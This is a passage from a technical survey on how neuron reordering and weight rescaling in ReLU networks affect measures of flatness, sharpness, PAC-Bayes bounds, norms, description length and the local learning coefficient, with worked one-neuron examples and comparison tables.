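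As in G-SGD, the basis depends on the positions of the neurons, so reordering them can change the measured flatness.

Yi and colleagues derive a PAC-Bayes bound that gets worse as the ratio between the largest and smallest basis path value grows. This may be because dividing by a small path product, as in the formula for $p_{22}$, makes the output very sensitive to it. They also plot the loss around two trained models. The one that generalized better lay in the flatter valley, but two models are too few to establish a correlation.

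### Flatness on the quotient

In the quotient of weight space, each orbit is a single point. For the one-neuron network with positive weights, the quotient is the line of possible slopes. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) constructs the quotient for networks with one hidden layer, where the orbits come from permutation and rescaling together.

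One way to make a flatness measure ignore rescaling is to split every small change to the weights into a vertical part, which moves along the orbit of equivalent rescaled weights and doesn't affect the function, and a horizontal part, which does. This method leaves out weight settings with hidden symmetries, such as those with inactive or duplicate neurons, although trained networks can come close to them.

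The quotient sometimes has simple coordinates. For example, a network with squared activations, $f(x)=\sum_i a_i(w_i\cdot x)^2$, depends on its weights only through the matrix $Q=\sum_i a_iw_iw_i^{\top}$, so one can study curvature and training in terms of $Q$.

In general, measuring flatness on the quotient requires a metric. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines quotient flatness as the trace of the Hessian on the quotient. For a network with one output that fits its $n$ training examples exactly, under half the squared error, this equals

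$$F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\nabla^Qf(x_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $\nabla^Q$ is the gradient on the quotient and the metric determines its length.

The definition allows any metric on the quotient. On the line of slopes, a metric can give a small change $ds$ the squared length $h(s)\,ds^2$ for any positive function $h$. Quotient flatness at $x=1$ is then $1/h(s)$, so a suitable $h$ can rank the slopes in any order. The relative metric gives a flatness of $2s^2$.

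Dong and Cheng's metric measures a change in the weights by how much it changes the network's outputs on the training inputs. Under squared error, the Hessian at a network that fits the data perfectly is proportional to this metric, so a Hessian trace computed with the metric could not distinguish between such networks.

Miyagawa also connects quotient flatness to training. Suppose SGD with batch size $B$ and step size $\eta$ moves on the quotient, close to a perfect fit. If small deviations from the fit do not grow in mean square from one step to the next, then

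$$F\le\frac{2B}{\eta}.$$

Let $g_i=\nabla^Qf(x_i)$ and let $A$ be the average of $g_ig_i^{\top}$ over a batch. One step multiplies a deviation by $I-\eta A$. If the deviation does not grow in any direction, then $\eta\,\mathbb E\operatorname{tr}(A^2)\le2\,\mathbb E\operatorname{tr}(A)=2F$. The left side is at least $\eta F^2/B$, so dividing by $F$ gives the bound $F\le2B/\eta$. Small batches and large steps therefore permit only flat solutions. With $B=5$ and $\eta=0.1$, the limit is 100.

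Miyagawa checked this bound on a network with 10 hidden neurons and 25 training examples, for 27 combinations of batch size and learning rate. All 11 stable combinations satisfied it. The check covers the inequality, not test error. The theorem describes SGD on the quotient, but ordinary SGD moves in weight space, where the copies $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ have very different stability limits.

### Sharpness for attention

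In attention layers, making perturbations proportional to the weights is not enough. Multiplying a head's queries by any invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose leaves the output unchanged, but adaptive sharpness is invariant only to changes that multiply each weight by its own factor. Suppose the entries of a query $q=(1,0)$ and a key $k=(1,0)$ are weights, and the score $q\cdot k$ is fitted to 1. The sum $\sum_i\theta_i^2H_{ii}$ is 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives $(0.71,\,0.71)$ twice and the same score, but the sum falls to 1. The ordinary trace is 2 in both cases, so here the rotation changes adaptive sharpness but not ordinary flatness.

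da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, designed a measure that respects the full symmetry of attention. They choose a metric compatible with the symmetry and follow its geodesics, the curves that take the place of straight lines. Geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss over all points that such curves reach from the trained weights within a given length, starting in a horizontal direction.

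Replacing the geodesics with straight lines gives adaptive sharpness. On the one-neuron network with the relative metric, a geodesic multiplies each weight by an exponential factor, so the highest loss occurs at slope $e^{\sqrt2\rho}$. The loss rises by 0.0115 at $\rho=0.1$, compared with 0.0107 for straight lines, and by 4.8 at $\rho=1$, compared with 1.8. The curvature of the paths matters only when the neighbourhood is large compared with the weights.

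Here too, more than one metric is compatible with the symmetry. Da Silva and colleagues compare choosing a metric to choosing a preconditioner for an optimizer, and they report results for two metrics.

### Removing rescaling from a PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound has the same problem as flatness, because the KL divergence between the prior $P$ and the distribution $Q$ of the noisy weights (the posterior) depends on the scale of the neurons. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, start from a standard bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $n$ training examples, for a number $t>0$ fixed in advance,

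$$\mathbb E_Q[\text{test error}]\le\mathbb E_Q[\text{training error}]+\frac{t}{8n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{t}.$$

The paper has $t^2$ in the middle term, where the standard proof gives $t$. With the $t$ that minimizes the bound, the last two terms add up to $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))/2n}$.

Their idea is to compare $Q$ and $P$ after mapping the random weights to something that rescaling doesn't change, such as the path-lifting together with the signs of the weights. Processing two random variables in the same way can only make them harder to tell apart, so the KL divergence cannot grow. The bound remains valid, because the output of the network depends on the weights only through the mapped values. This gives the chain

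$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{lifted}}\;\le\;\min_{\text{random rescalings}}\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;\min_{\text{fixed rescalings}}\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P).$$

The guarantee holds for the lifted divergence with the original prior. Every other quantity in the chain is at least as large, so the guarantee still holds if one chooses the rescaling to suit the trained network.

The lifted divergence is hard to compute even for Gaussian weights, because path values are products of weights and products of Gaussians are not Gaussian. There is no general formula for random rescalings either. Rouchouse and colleagues therefore compute the minimum over fixed rescalings. Their algorithm provably reaches this minimum because the problem becomes convex after a change of variables.

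In the one-neuron example of the previous section, with a prior of standard deviation 0.1 and noise of 10% on each weight, the divergence at $(\lambda,\,1/\lambda)$ is

$$\tfrac12\big(101\,(\lambda^2+\lambda^{-2})-2\big),$$

a convex function of $\ln\lambda$ with its minimum, 100, at $\lambda=1$. The search ends there whichever copy it starts from.

Rouchouse and colleagues applied the method to fully connected networks of various widths on MNIST, which averaged 97.5% test accuracy, and to a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 86%. The divergence typically became about 4 times smaller and the bound about 2 times smaller, as the square root in the formula suggests. On 60,000 examples, a divergence of 120,000 adds 1 to the bound, which makes it vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1, while a divergence of 30,000 adds only 0.5. Some of their vacuous bounds became informative this way. However,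 a tighter bound for one network does not imply that the bound ranks many networks correctly.

### The 2023 comparison

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether invariant sharpness ranks networks correctly. They mainly used adaptive sharpness with a separate worst-case weight change for each batch of 256 examples, which was one of the most promising versions in earlier work. The table summarizes the results. ImageNet is a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. A vision transformer treats an image as a sequence of patches.

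| Networks | What differed | Rank correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | Close to zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP models, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, epochs, weight decay, augmentation | No useful relation on ImageNet, negative on altered image sets |
| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on MNLI | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
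| ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation, training method | 0.30 and −0.36 for two versions of the measure |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | As for the ResNets | −0.68 for one version |

The lack of correlation was not due to the networks performing alike, because test error on ImageNet ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, and the BERT models' errors on one set of unusual sentence pairs ranged from 45% to 95%. It was not due to incomplete training either, because the CIFAR-10 tests included only networks with at most 1% training error.

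Andriushchenko and colleagues found that among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks generalized better, but this relation did not hold when they compared all of the ResNets together. Their result is compatible with Kwon's, because Kwon's networks all had the same augmentation and architecture.

One explanation is that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. In both kinds of CIFAR-10 network, higher learning rates led to lower adaptive sharpness. High learning rates often help when a network is trained from scratch, so flatter networks then tend to generalize better. But fine-tuning a CLIP model with a high learning rate destroys features it learned from a much larger dataset, and the resulting flatter models did worse on sketches and other altered images.

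Sharpness also depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Once the classifier labels every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs lowers the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness towards zero without changing any label. This changes the function the network computes, so it can still affect a rescaling-invariant measure. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested versions of these measures that divide the outputs by their standard deviation, but these did not predict test error reliably either.

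### Evidence since 2023

Da Silva and colleagues attribute the failure to the symmetries that adaptive sharpness does not account for. They report that geodesic sharpness correlates more strongly with generalization than any earlier measure they knew of, on large vision transformers and on language models. This supports the idea that attention symmetries had hidden a relation between sharpness and generalization.

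It cannot be the whole explanation, because adaptive sharpness also failed to rank the ResNets, which have no attention. Adaptive sharpness is invariant to the ResNets' ReLU rescaling and to the free scale of weights before normalization. In vision transformers, its invariance covers the approximate rescaling symmetry of GELU neurons.

Theoretical support is more limited. Vardhan and colleagues prove, under strict conditions, that the flattest networks generalize. Their theorems concern the flattest copy in each orbit, so rescaling does not affect them. The counterexample with inputs of 0 and 1 needs an input coordinate that is 0 in every training example, which does not happen with the Gaussian inputs the theorems assume.

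In experiments by Fan and colleagues, however, networks trained on more data had smaller low-loss regions even after the correction for weight size.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, suggest that sharpness measures something other than generalization. The usual argument for flat minima assumes that the test loss is the training loss shifted sideways, so that the loss rises less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. But the two losses may differ in some other way, and then the flat minimum can have the larger gap between them.

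What flatness does limit is how strongly the output reacts to the input. The first layer computes $Wx$, so it multiplies the weights and the input together, and the chain rule gives

$$\lVert\nabla_xf\rVert^2\le\frac{\lVert W\rVert^2\,\lVert\nabla_Wf\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

At a perfect fit under squared error, the average of $\lVert\nabla_Wf\rVert^2$ over the training examples equals the trace of the first layer's Hessian. The numerator is therefore squared weight size times curvature, the same product as in Petzka's measure. A small product implies that the function is smooth around the training inputs. Miyagawa's theorem is the corresponding result for quotient flatness.

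Chen and colleagues found that sharpness correlated with such measures of sensitivity in 181 pretrained vision transformers. Smoothness leads to generalization only with further assumptions about the data. Miyagawa assumes that the training inputs cover the distribution closely enough, and Petzka and colleagues assume that nearby points share a label.

### Why invariance is not enough

Rescaled copies of a network have the same test error, so a measure that differs between them cannot predict test error for every network. A measure of the function must therefore be invariant to rescaling. Ordinary sharpness can still correlate with test error if training happens to produce networks of similar scale.

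Invariance alone barely restricts the choice of measure, since even a measure that equals 7 for every network is invariant. For a less trivial comparison, the next table applies several measures to copies of the slope-1 and slope-2 networks, each at zero loss on its own target with $x=1$.

| Measure | Slope 1 at $(1,1)$ | Slope 1 at $(10,\,0.1)$ | Slope 2 at $(1.41,\,1.41)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 | 4 |
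| Relative flatness, incoming weight | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Adaptive curvature $\sum_i\theta_i^2H_{ii}$ | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Trace in path coordinates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quotient flatness, relative metric | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Every measure except the plain trace gives the two copies of slope 1 the same value. These measures disagree on whether slope 2 is sharper. If the true rules have slopes 1 and 2, both networks generalize perfectly, so ranking them by sharpness doesn't help predict their test error.

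Andriushchenko and colleagues make the same point with diagonal linear networks, where the prediction is $\beta\cdot x$ and each entry of $\beta$ is a product $u_iv_i$ of two weights. Assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally large. None of the measures below changes when $u_i$ is multiplied by a positive factor and $v_i$ is divided by it. The measures differ in how far each weight may move and in whether they average over the moves or take the worst one.

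| Permitted moves | Average or worst case | Resulting measure | $\beta=(2,0,0,0)$ | $\beta=(1,1,1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\lvert u_i/v_i\rvert}$ for $u_i$, inverse for $v_i$ | Average | $\sum_i\lvert\beta_i\rvert$ | 2 | 4 |
| $\sqrt{\lvert u_i/v_i\rvert}$ for $u_i$, inverse for $v_i$ | Worst | $\max_i\lvert\beta_i\rvert$ | 2 | 1 |
| Proportional to weight size | Average | $\sum_i\beta_i^2$ | 4 | 4 |
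| Proportional to weight size | Worst | $\max_i\beta_i^2$ | 4 | 1 |

The sum of absolute values is small for sparse rules, which use few inputs, and the maximum is small for rules that spread their weight evenly. Which one predicts test error depends on whether the true rule is sparse. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a task with 200 inputs, 90% of them irrelevant. Even the measure suited to sparse rules had a rank correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss. They could pick that measure in advance only because they had chosen the true rule.

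## What each symmetry implies for judging simplicity from weights

Besides flatness, people judge a network's simplicity by the L2 norm of its weights, the number of bits needed to write the weights down, the volume of weight space that computes the same function, and the local learning coefficient, which describes how fast that volume shrinks as the required fit gets tighter. Reordering neurons changes none of these measures. Rescaling layers changes several of them, which can reverse which of two functions is judged simpler.

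### Reordering adds a counting term

Norm, curvature, rounding error and volume are the same for every ordering of the neurons, so reordering neurons cannot make a ranking based on weights disagree with one based on functions. The only thing left to account for is the number of orderings.

A layer of 100 distinct neurons has $100!$ orderings, and $\log_2 100!\approx525$. A file that lists the neurons therefore uses about 525 bits to record an order that doesn't affect the function. A code that assumes the neurons are sorted can save these bits. For example, if two distinct neurons each have 1,024 possible settings, an ordered pair takes 20 bits and an unordered pair takes 19.

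Duplicate neurons reduce the count, because swapping identical neurons gives the same weights. If the layer contains groups of $m_1,m_2,\dots$ identical neurons, the number of orderings is

$$\frac{n!}{m_1!\,m_2!\cdots}.$$

The redundancy from reordering 100 neurons falls from 525 to 475 bits if they form 50 identical pairs, and to zero if they are all identical. Such networks are still easier to describe, because a description can list each distinct neuron once.

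The counting term is the same for all networks that have the same shape and distinct neurons, so it cancels when we compare two of them. It is also small. For the MNIST network with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons, it is about 84,000 bits, or 0.014% of the 614 million bits that the weights take up at 32 bits each.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* puts both symmetries into one formula. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of functions such that everything the architecture can compute lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. Its logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick out a function to that accuracy. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer of at least two neurons and bounded weights, the paper proves that for small $\varepsilon$

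$$\log_2N(\varepsilon)=(S-H)\log_2\frac1\varepsilon-\log_2G+\text{a bounded term},$$

where $S$ is the number of weights, $H$ the number of hidden neurons and $G$ the number of orderings. The bounded term depends on neither $\varepsilon$ nor $G$.

A network with 10 inputs, $H=100$ hidden neurons and one output has $S=1{,}201$ parameters. Permutation saves 525 bits at any accuracy $\varepsilon$. Rescaling saves another 100 bits each time $\varepsilon$ halves, so after six halvings it saves more than permutation. An earlier analysis, *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023), used only permutation and so left out the saving from rescaling.

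### How rescaling reverses a ranking

Rescaling weights can change which of two networks has the smaller norm without changing either function. A one-neuron network $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ with slope 1 has squared norm 100.01 when stored as $(w,a)=(10,\,0.1)$, while one with slope 2 has squared norm 4 when stored as $(\sqrt{2},\,\sqrt{2})$. Judged by norm, the slope-2 network is much simpler. But storing the slope-1 network as $(1,1)$ gives it squared norm 2, which reverses the ranking.

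An identity shows where the trouble comes from. Write $s=aw$ for the slope and $\Delta=w^2-a^2$ for the imbalance. Then

$$w^2+a^2=\sqrt{\Delta^2+4s^2}.$$

The squared norm depends on both the slope $s$, which describes the function, and the imbalance $\Delta$, which describes the weights' position on the rescaling orbit. At the weights $(10,\,0.1)$, nearly all of the squared norm comes from $\Delta=99.99$.

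The smallest squared norm on each orbit doesn't depend on which copy we start from. It occurs at $\Delta=0$ and equals $2|aw|$, which is 2 for slope 1 and 4 for slope 2. Weight decay drives the imbalance $\Delta$ towards zero, so after enough decay the plain norm is close to this minimum and ranks the two functions in the same way.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur's thesis, applies the same idea to whole networks. It defines a function's complexity as the smallest norm among all weights that compute it. For one hidden layer and one output, the smallest squared norm is

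$$\min\;2\sum_i|a_i|\quad\text{with every }\lVert w_i\rVert\le1,$$

where the minimum is over networks that compute the function. Penalizing the squares of all the weights thus amounts to penalizing the absolute values of the outgoing weights, the kind of penalty that favours using few neurons.

### The path norm is a minimum over rescalings

For a deep network, searching the orbit for the smallest norm can take many steps, but one version of the minimum has a simple formula. Let $M(\theta)$ be the length of the longest incoming weight vector of any hidden or output neuron. Neyshabur and colleagues use a lemma that relates $M$ to the path norm, the length of the vector $\pi(\theta)$ of path products. For a layered network with $D$ weight matrices, one output and no biases,

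$$\lVert\pi(\theta)\rVert=\min_{\theta'\sim\theta}M(\theta')^{D},$$

where the minimum runs over all rescaled copies $\theta'$ of $\theta$.

The proof is short for one hidden layer, where $D=2$. Each hidden neuron's incoming length is at most $M$, and so is the length of the output's incoming vector $a$, so

$$\lVert\pi\rVert^2=\sum_ia_i^2\lVert w_i\rVert^2\le M^2\sum_ia_i^2\le M^4.$$

Every rescaled copy therefore has $M^2\ge\lVert\pi\rVert$. Rescaling each hidden neuron so that its incoming weight vector has length $\sqrt{\lVert\pi\rVert}$ gives equality, because the output's incoming vector then has the same length.

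Suppose two neurons have (incoming, outgoing) weights $(1,2)$ and $(3,-1)$. Their path products are 2 and $-3$, so the path norm is $\sqrt{13}\approx3.61$. With these weights, the longest incoming vector has length 3, so $M^2=9$. Rescaling the neurons so that both incoming weights are 1.90 changes the outgoing weights to 1.05 and $-1.58$. The output's incoming vector then also has length 1.90, so $M^2$ falls to 3.61, matching the path norm.

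The path norm is the square root of the network's output when every weight is squared and the input is all ones, so computing it takes one forward pass. In the example the output is $1\times4+9\times1=13$.

Rescaling and reordering leave the path norm unchanged, but two networks can compute the same function without being rescaled or reordered copies of each other. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds* proves that, among quasianalytic maps (a broad class of smooth maps), only permutation, rescaling and their combinations preserve the function across the whole weight space. Some special weights still have additional, hidden symmetries. The next table shows three networks that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and lie on different orbits.

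| Neurons $(w,a)$ | Smallest squared L2 norm on the orbit | Path norm | Sum of absolute path products |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,0.5)$, $(1,0.5)$ | 2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| $(1,2)$, $(1,-1)$ | 6 | 2.24 | 3 |

Two neurons that partly cancel each other raise all three measures. Duplication lowers the path norm, and $n$ copies reduce it to $1/\sqrt n$ of its original value. The thesis similarly copies a neuron and averages the copies to show that a bound on the path norm cannot ensure generalization in networks with more than two weight layers unless their width is also limited. The sum of absolute path products does not have this problem.

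### Bits needed to write the weights down

The effect of rescaling on description length depends on how we round the weights. Suppose we let each weight move, with the others fixed, as long as the loss rises by no more than 0.005. For the one-neuron network at $x=1$ with half the squared error, the incoming weight may move by $0.1/|a|$ and the outgoing weight by $0.1/|w|$. Storing a weight to within this tolerance takes about $\log_2(\text{weight}/\text{tolerance})$ bits, if we ignore signs and whole-bit rounding.

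At $(1,1)$ both tolerances are 0.1, so each weight takes 3.3 bits and the total is 6.6. At $(10,\,0.1)$ the tolerances are 1 and 0.01. If each weight has its own spacing, the total is still 6.6 bits. If they share one, it must be 0.01, and the total rises to 13.3 bits. The slope-2 network at $(1.41,\,1.41)$ takes 8.6 bits either way. Sharing a spacing therefore makes the slope-1 network at $(10,\,0.1)$ look more complex than the slope-2 network, as the norm does.

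Individual spacings remove the effect of rescaling in general, because a weight's tolerance grows in proportion to the weight. For a weight $\theta_i$ with curvature $H_{ii}$ and allowed rise $\epsilon$ in the loss, the number of bits is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\theta_i^2H_{ii}}{2\epsilon}.$$

The quantity $\theta_i^2H_{ii}$ is the one that adaptive sharpness adds up.

The sender can also choose which rescaled copy of the network to send. If sender and receiver agree that the first incoming weight of every hidden neuron has absolute value 1, the sender rescales the network to match and transmits only that weight's sign. This saves one number per hidden neuron, which is why the covering number has exponent $S-H$.

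### Volume

Dinh and colleagues showed that the total volume of weights that give nearly the same outputs is infinite for every function with nonzero weights on both sides of a neuron, so this volume can't rank functions by simplicity. There are two common ways to get a finite number.

One is to measure only the region that straight lines from the trained weights can reach without leaving the low-loss area. Fan and colleagues call this the star-convex basin volume. They found that it is the same for two rescaled copies of a network with two weights, and noted that nothing guarantees this in general. Rescaling is linear, so it maps straight lines to straight lines and carries one basin exactly onto the other. The volume changes by the product of all the factors. For a neuron with $n_{\text{in}}$ incoming weights, including its bias, and $n_{\text{out}}$ outgoing ones, that product is

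$$c^{\,n_{\text{in}}-n_{\text{out}}}.$$

Rescaling a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight leaves the volume unchanged. A neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network has 4,001 incoming weights and 10 outgoing ones, so rescaling it by 1% multiplies the volume by about $10^{17}$.

The other way is to weight the volume by a prior over weights. Zhang and colleagues use $P(f)$, the probability that randomly initialized weights compute the function $f$. This probability includes every copy in the orbit, so it doesn't depend on which copy training reached. In the one-neuron example with standard normal priors, the probability is 1.3% for slopes near 1 and 0.4% for slopes near 2, or about 6 and 8 bits.

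An older theorem links $P(f)$ to test error. If $f$ fits all $m$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{test error}\le\frac{\ln\frac1{P(f)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{m}.$$

For example, a function with prior probability $e^{-100}$ that fits 500 examples has a test error of at most 21%, with 95% confidence.

Zhang and colleagues tested $P(f)$ on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They lowered test accuracy by adding more wrongly labeled images to the training data. For both a small fully connected network and ResNet-50, test accuracy tracked the logarithm of $P(f)$ closely and flatness more loosely. When they trained the fully connected network with Adam or with Entropy-SGD, an optimizer that searches for flat regions, accuracy no longer tracked flatness but still tracked $P(f)$. They estimated $P(f)$ from the labels the network assigned, using a formula for infinitely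 wide networks. This estimate doesn't use the trained weights, so it depends on the function, the architecture and the prior.

### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use the rate at which volume shrinks instead of its size. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest value. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero,

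$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance takes about $\lambda$ more bits. For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$ the low-loss region is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. For $w_1^2w_2^4$ the region has long flat arms, and $\lambda=\tfrac14$. A model with $d$ weights and no flat directions has $\lambda=d/2$.

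Neither symmetry changes $\lambda$. Reordering preserves volumes, and rescaling multiplies $V(\epsilon)$ by the same constant at every tolerance, which changes $c$ but not the exponent. For example, rescaling the MNIST neuron by 1% shifts the description length by 57 bits at every tolerance, so halving the tolerance adds the same number of bits as before. Lau and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of weights that preserves the loss. Their proof relies on the limit $\epsilon\to0$, because the volume at a fixed tolerance can change.

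Singular learning theory, the theory behind $\lambda$, was built for models with flat directions, which every ReLU network has because of rescaling. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) proves that, unless the network is trivial, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at any weights that reproduce the true data distribution. Formulas that divide by the Hessian's determinant, such as the standard Laplace approximation, are therefore invalid at those weights.

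But rescaling explains very little of the flatness in a trained network. Lau and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ at around 1,000 for networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons trained on MNIST. These networks have 1,863,690 weights, so without flat directions $\lambda$ would be half that, 931,845. Rescaling removes one dimension for each of the 2,048 hidden neurons, which lowers $\lambda$ only to 930,821.

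These are estimates, and unlike $\lambda$, they can differ between copies of the same network. The estimator samples weights near the trained weights $\theta^*$ and measures how much the loss rises on average. A penalty $\tfrac\gamma2\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$ keeps the samples close to $\theta^*$, but it uses ordinary distance, which rescaling changes. The one-neuron network has $\lambda=\tfrac12$ at every copy of every nonzero slope. With 1,000 examples at $x=1$ and $\gamma=100$, treating the loss as quadratic, the estimator gives 0.37 at $(1,1)$ and 0.50 at $(10,\,0.1)$.

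Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on small ReLU networks by rescaling two neighbouring layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed constant, but only because they used the known factor to set a separate step size for each layer by hand. Otherwise the sampler would have needed impractically small steps. In a trained network, the factor is unknown, so the sampler would have to learn the step sizes.

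Invariance also does not make $\lambda$ a measure of how simple a function is in itself. Lau and colleagues give the example

$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is $\tfrac12$ at $f_1$ and $\tfrac1{16}$ at $f_2$, so the lookup table counts as simpler. The coefficient measures how precisely one must set this particular model's weights to obtain a function. They think that in real networks, whose weights work more like source code than tuning knobs, the two notions of simplicity may be closer, but this is a conjecture.

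The next table summarizes the effect of each symmetry. The bits are for an allowed loss rise of 0.005.

| Measure | Does reordering change it? | Does rescaling change it? | Slope 1 at $(1,1)$ | Slope 1 at $(10,\,0.1)$ | Slope 2 at $(1.41,\,1.41)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 norm | No | Yes | 2 | 100.01 | 4 |
| Smallest squared L2 norm on the orbit | No | No | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Path norm | No | No | 1 | 1 | 2 |
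| Trace of the Hessian | No | Yes | 2 | 100.01 | 4 |
| Bits, one shared spacing | No | Yes | 6.6 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| Bits, a spacing for each weight | No | No | 6.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Total low-loss volume | No | No | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Basin volume along straight lines | No | Yes, unless $n_{\text{in}}=n_{\text{out}}$ | – | – | – |
| Prior probability of a slope within 0.1 | No | No | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
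| Local learning coefficient | No | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Does the position on the orbit matter?

One view is that the choice among weights that compute the same function is arbitrary, like the choice between metres and feet. Pal and Rai hold that a quantity that changes while the function stays the same describes the chosen weights and not what the network learned. Neyshabur's thesis calls the function the "true object of interest", and Dong and Cheng argue that the right space to study is the quotient, where weights related by a symmetry count as the same point.

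The argument is strongest for quantities that ought to describe predictions. Pal and Rai's example is the uncertainty that a standard Laplace approximation assigns to a prediction. For the one-neuron network with a single example at $x=1$ and noise variance 1, their formulas give a predicted output variance of 0.83 at $(1,1)$ and 1.00 at $(10,\,0.1)$. Both weight settings make the same predictions, so nothing about the function can justify the different variances. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) applies the same reasoning to bounds on how far two networks' outputs can differ. Rescaling doesn't change that difference, so a good bound should not change either.

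The opposing view is that the position is informative because it predicts how the network's function changes when the weights are perturbed or trained. Fixed-size weight noise damages the copy at $(10,\,0.1)$ far more than the one at $(1,1)$, and a single gradient step turns the two copies into different functions. The position also reflects the starting weights, because gradient flow conserves the imbalance.

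Each view is right about a different question. Whether slope 1 is simpler than slope 2 is a question about functions, so answering it requires a quantity that is constant on the orbit. Whether a particular copy will survive rounding to 4 bits depends on the function, its weights and the rounding procedure. In the one-neuron network, $s$ is enough to answer the first question, but the second also requires $\Delta$. The norm is a poor measure for either question because it combines $s$ and $\Delta$ into one number.

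How much we can learn from a network's position among its rescaled copies also depends on the procedure, since proportional noise and Path-SGD treat all these copies alike. We learn nothing from neuron order under any of these procedures, so the two views disagree only about rescaling.

Properties of the weights are easiest to confuse with properties of the function when explaining why training finds simple functions. The starting weights can affect which function gradient descent reaches, so an explanation of training may have to include them. But all symmetric copies of a network compute the same function, so a measure of that function's simplicity should not depend on which copy training reaches. For instance, a finding that gradient descent tends to reach networks with small norms describes training. To conclude that it favors simple functions, one must also show that the small norms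 come from the functions, for example by comparing the smallest norm on each orbit (the set of symmetric copies of a network).
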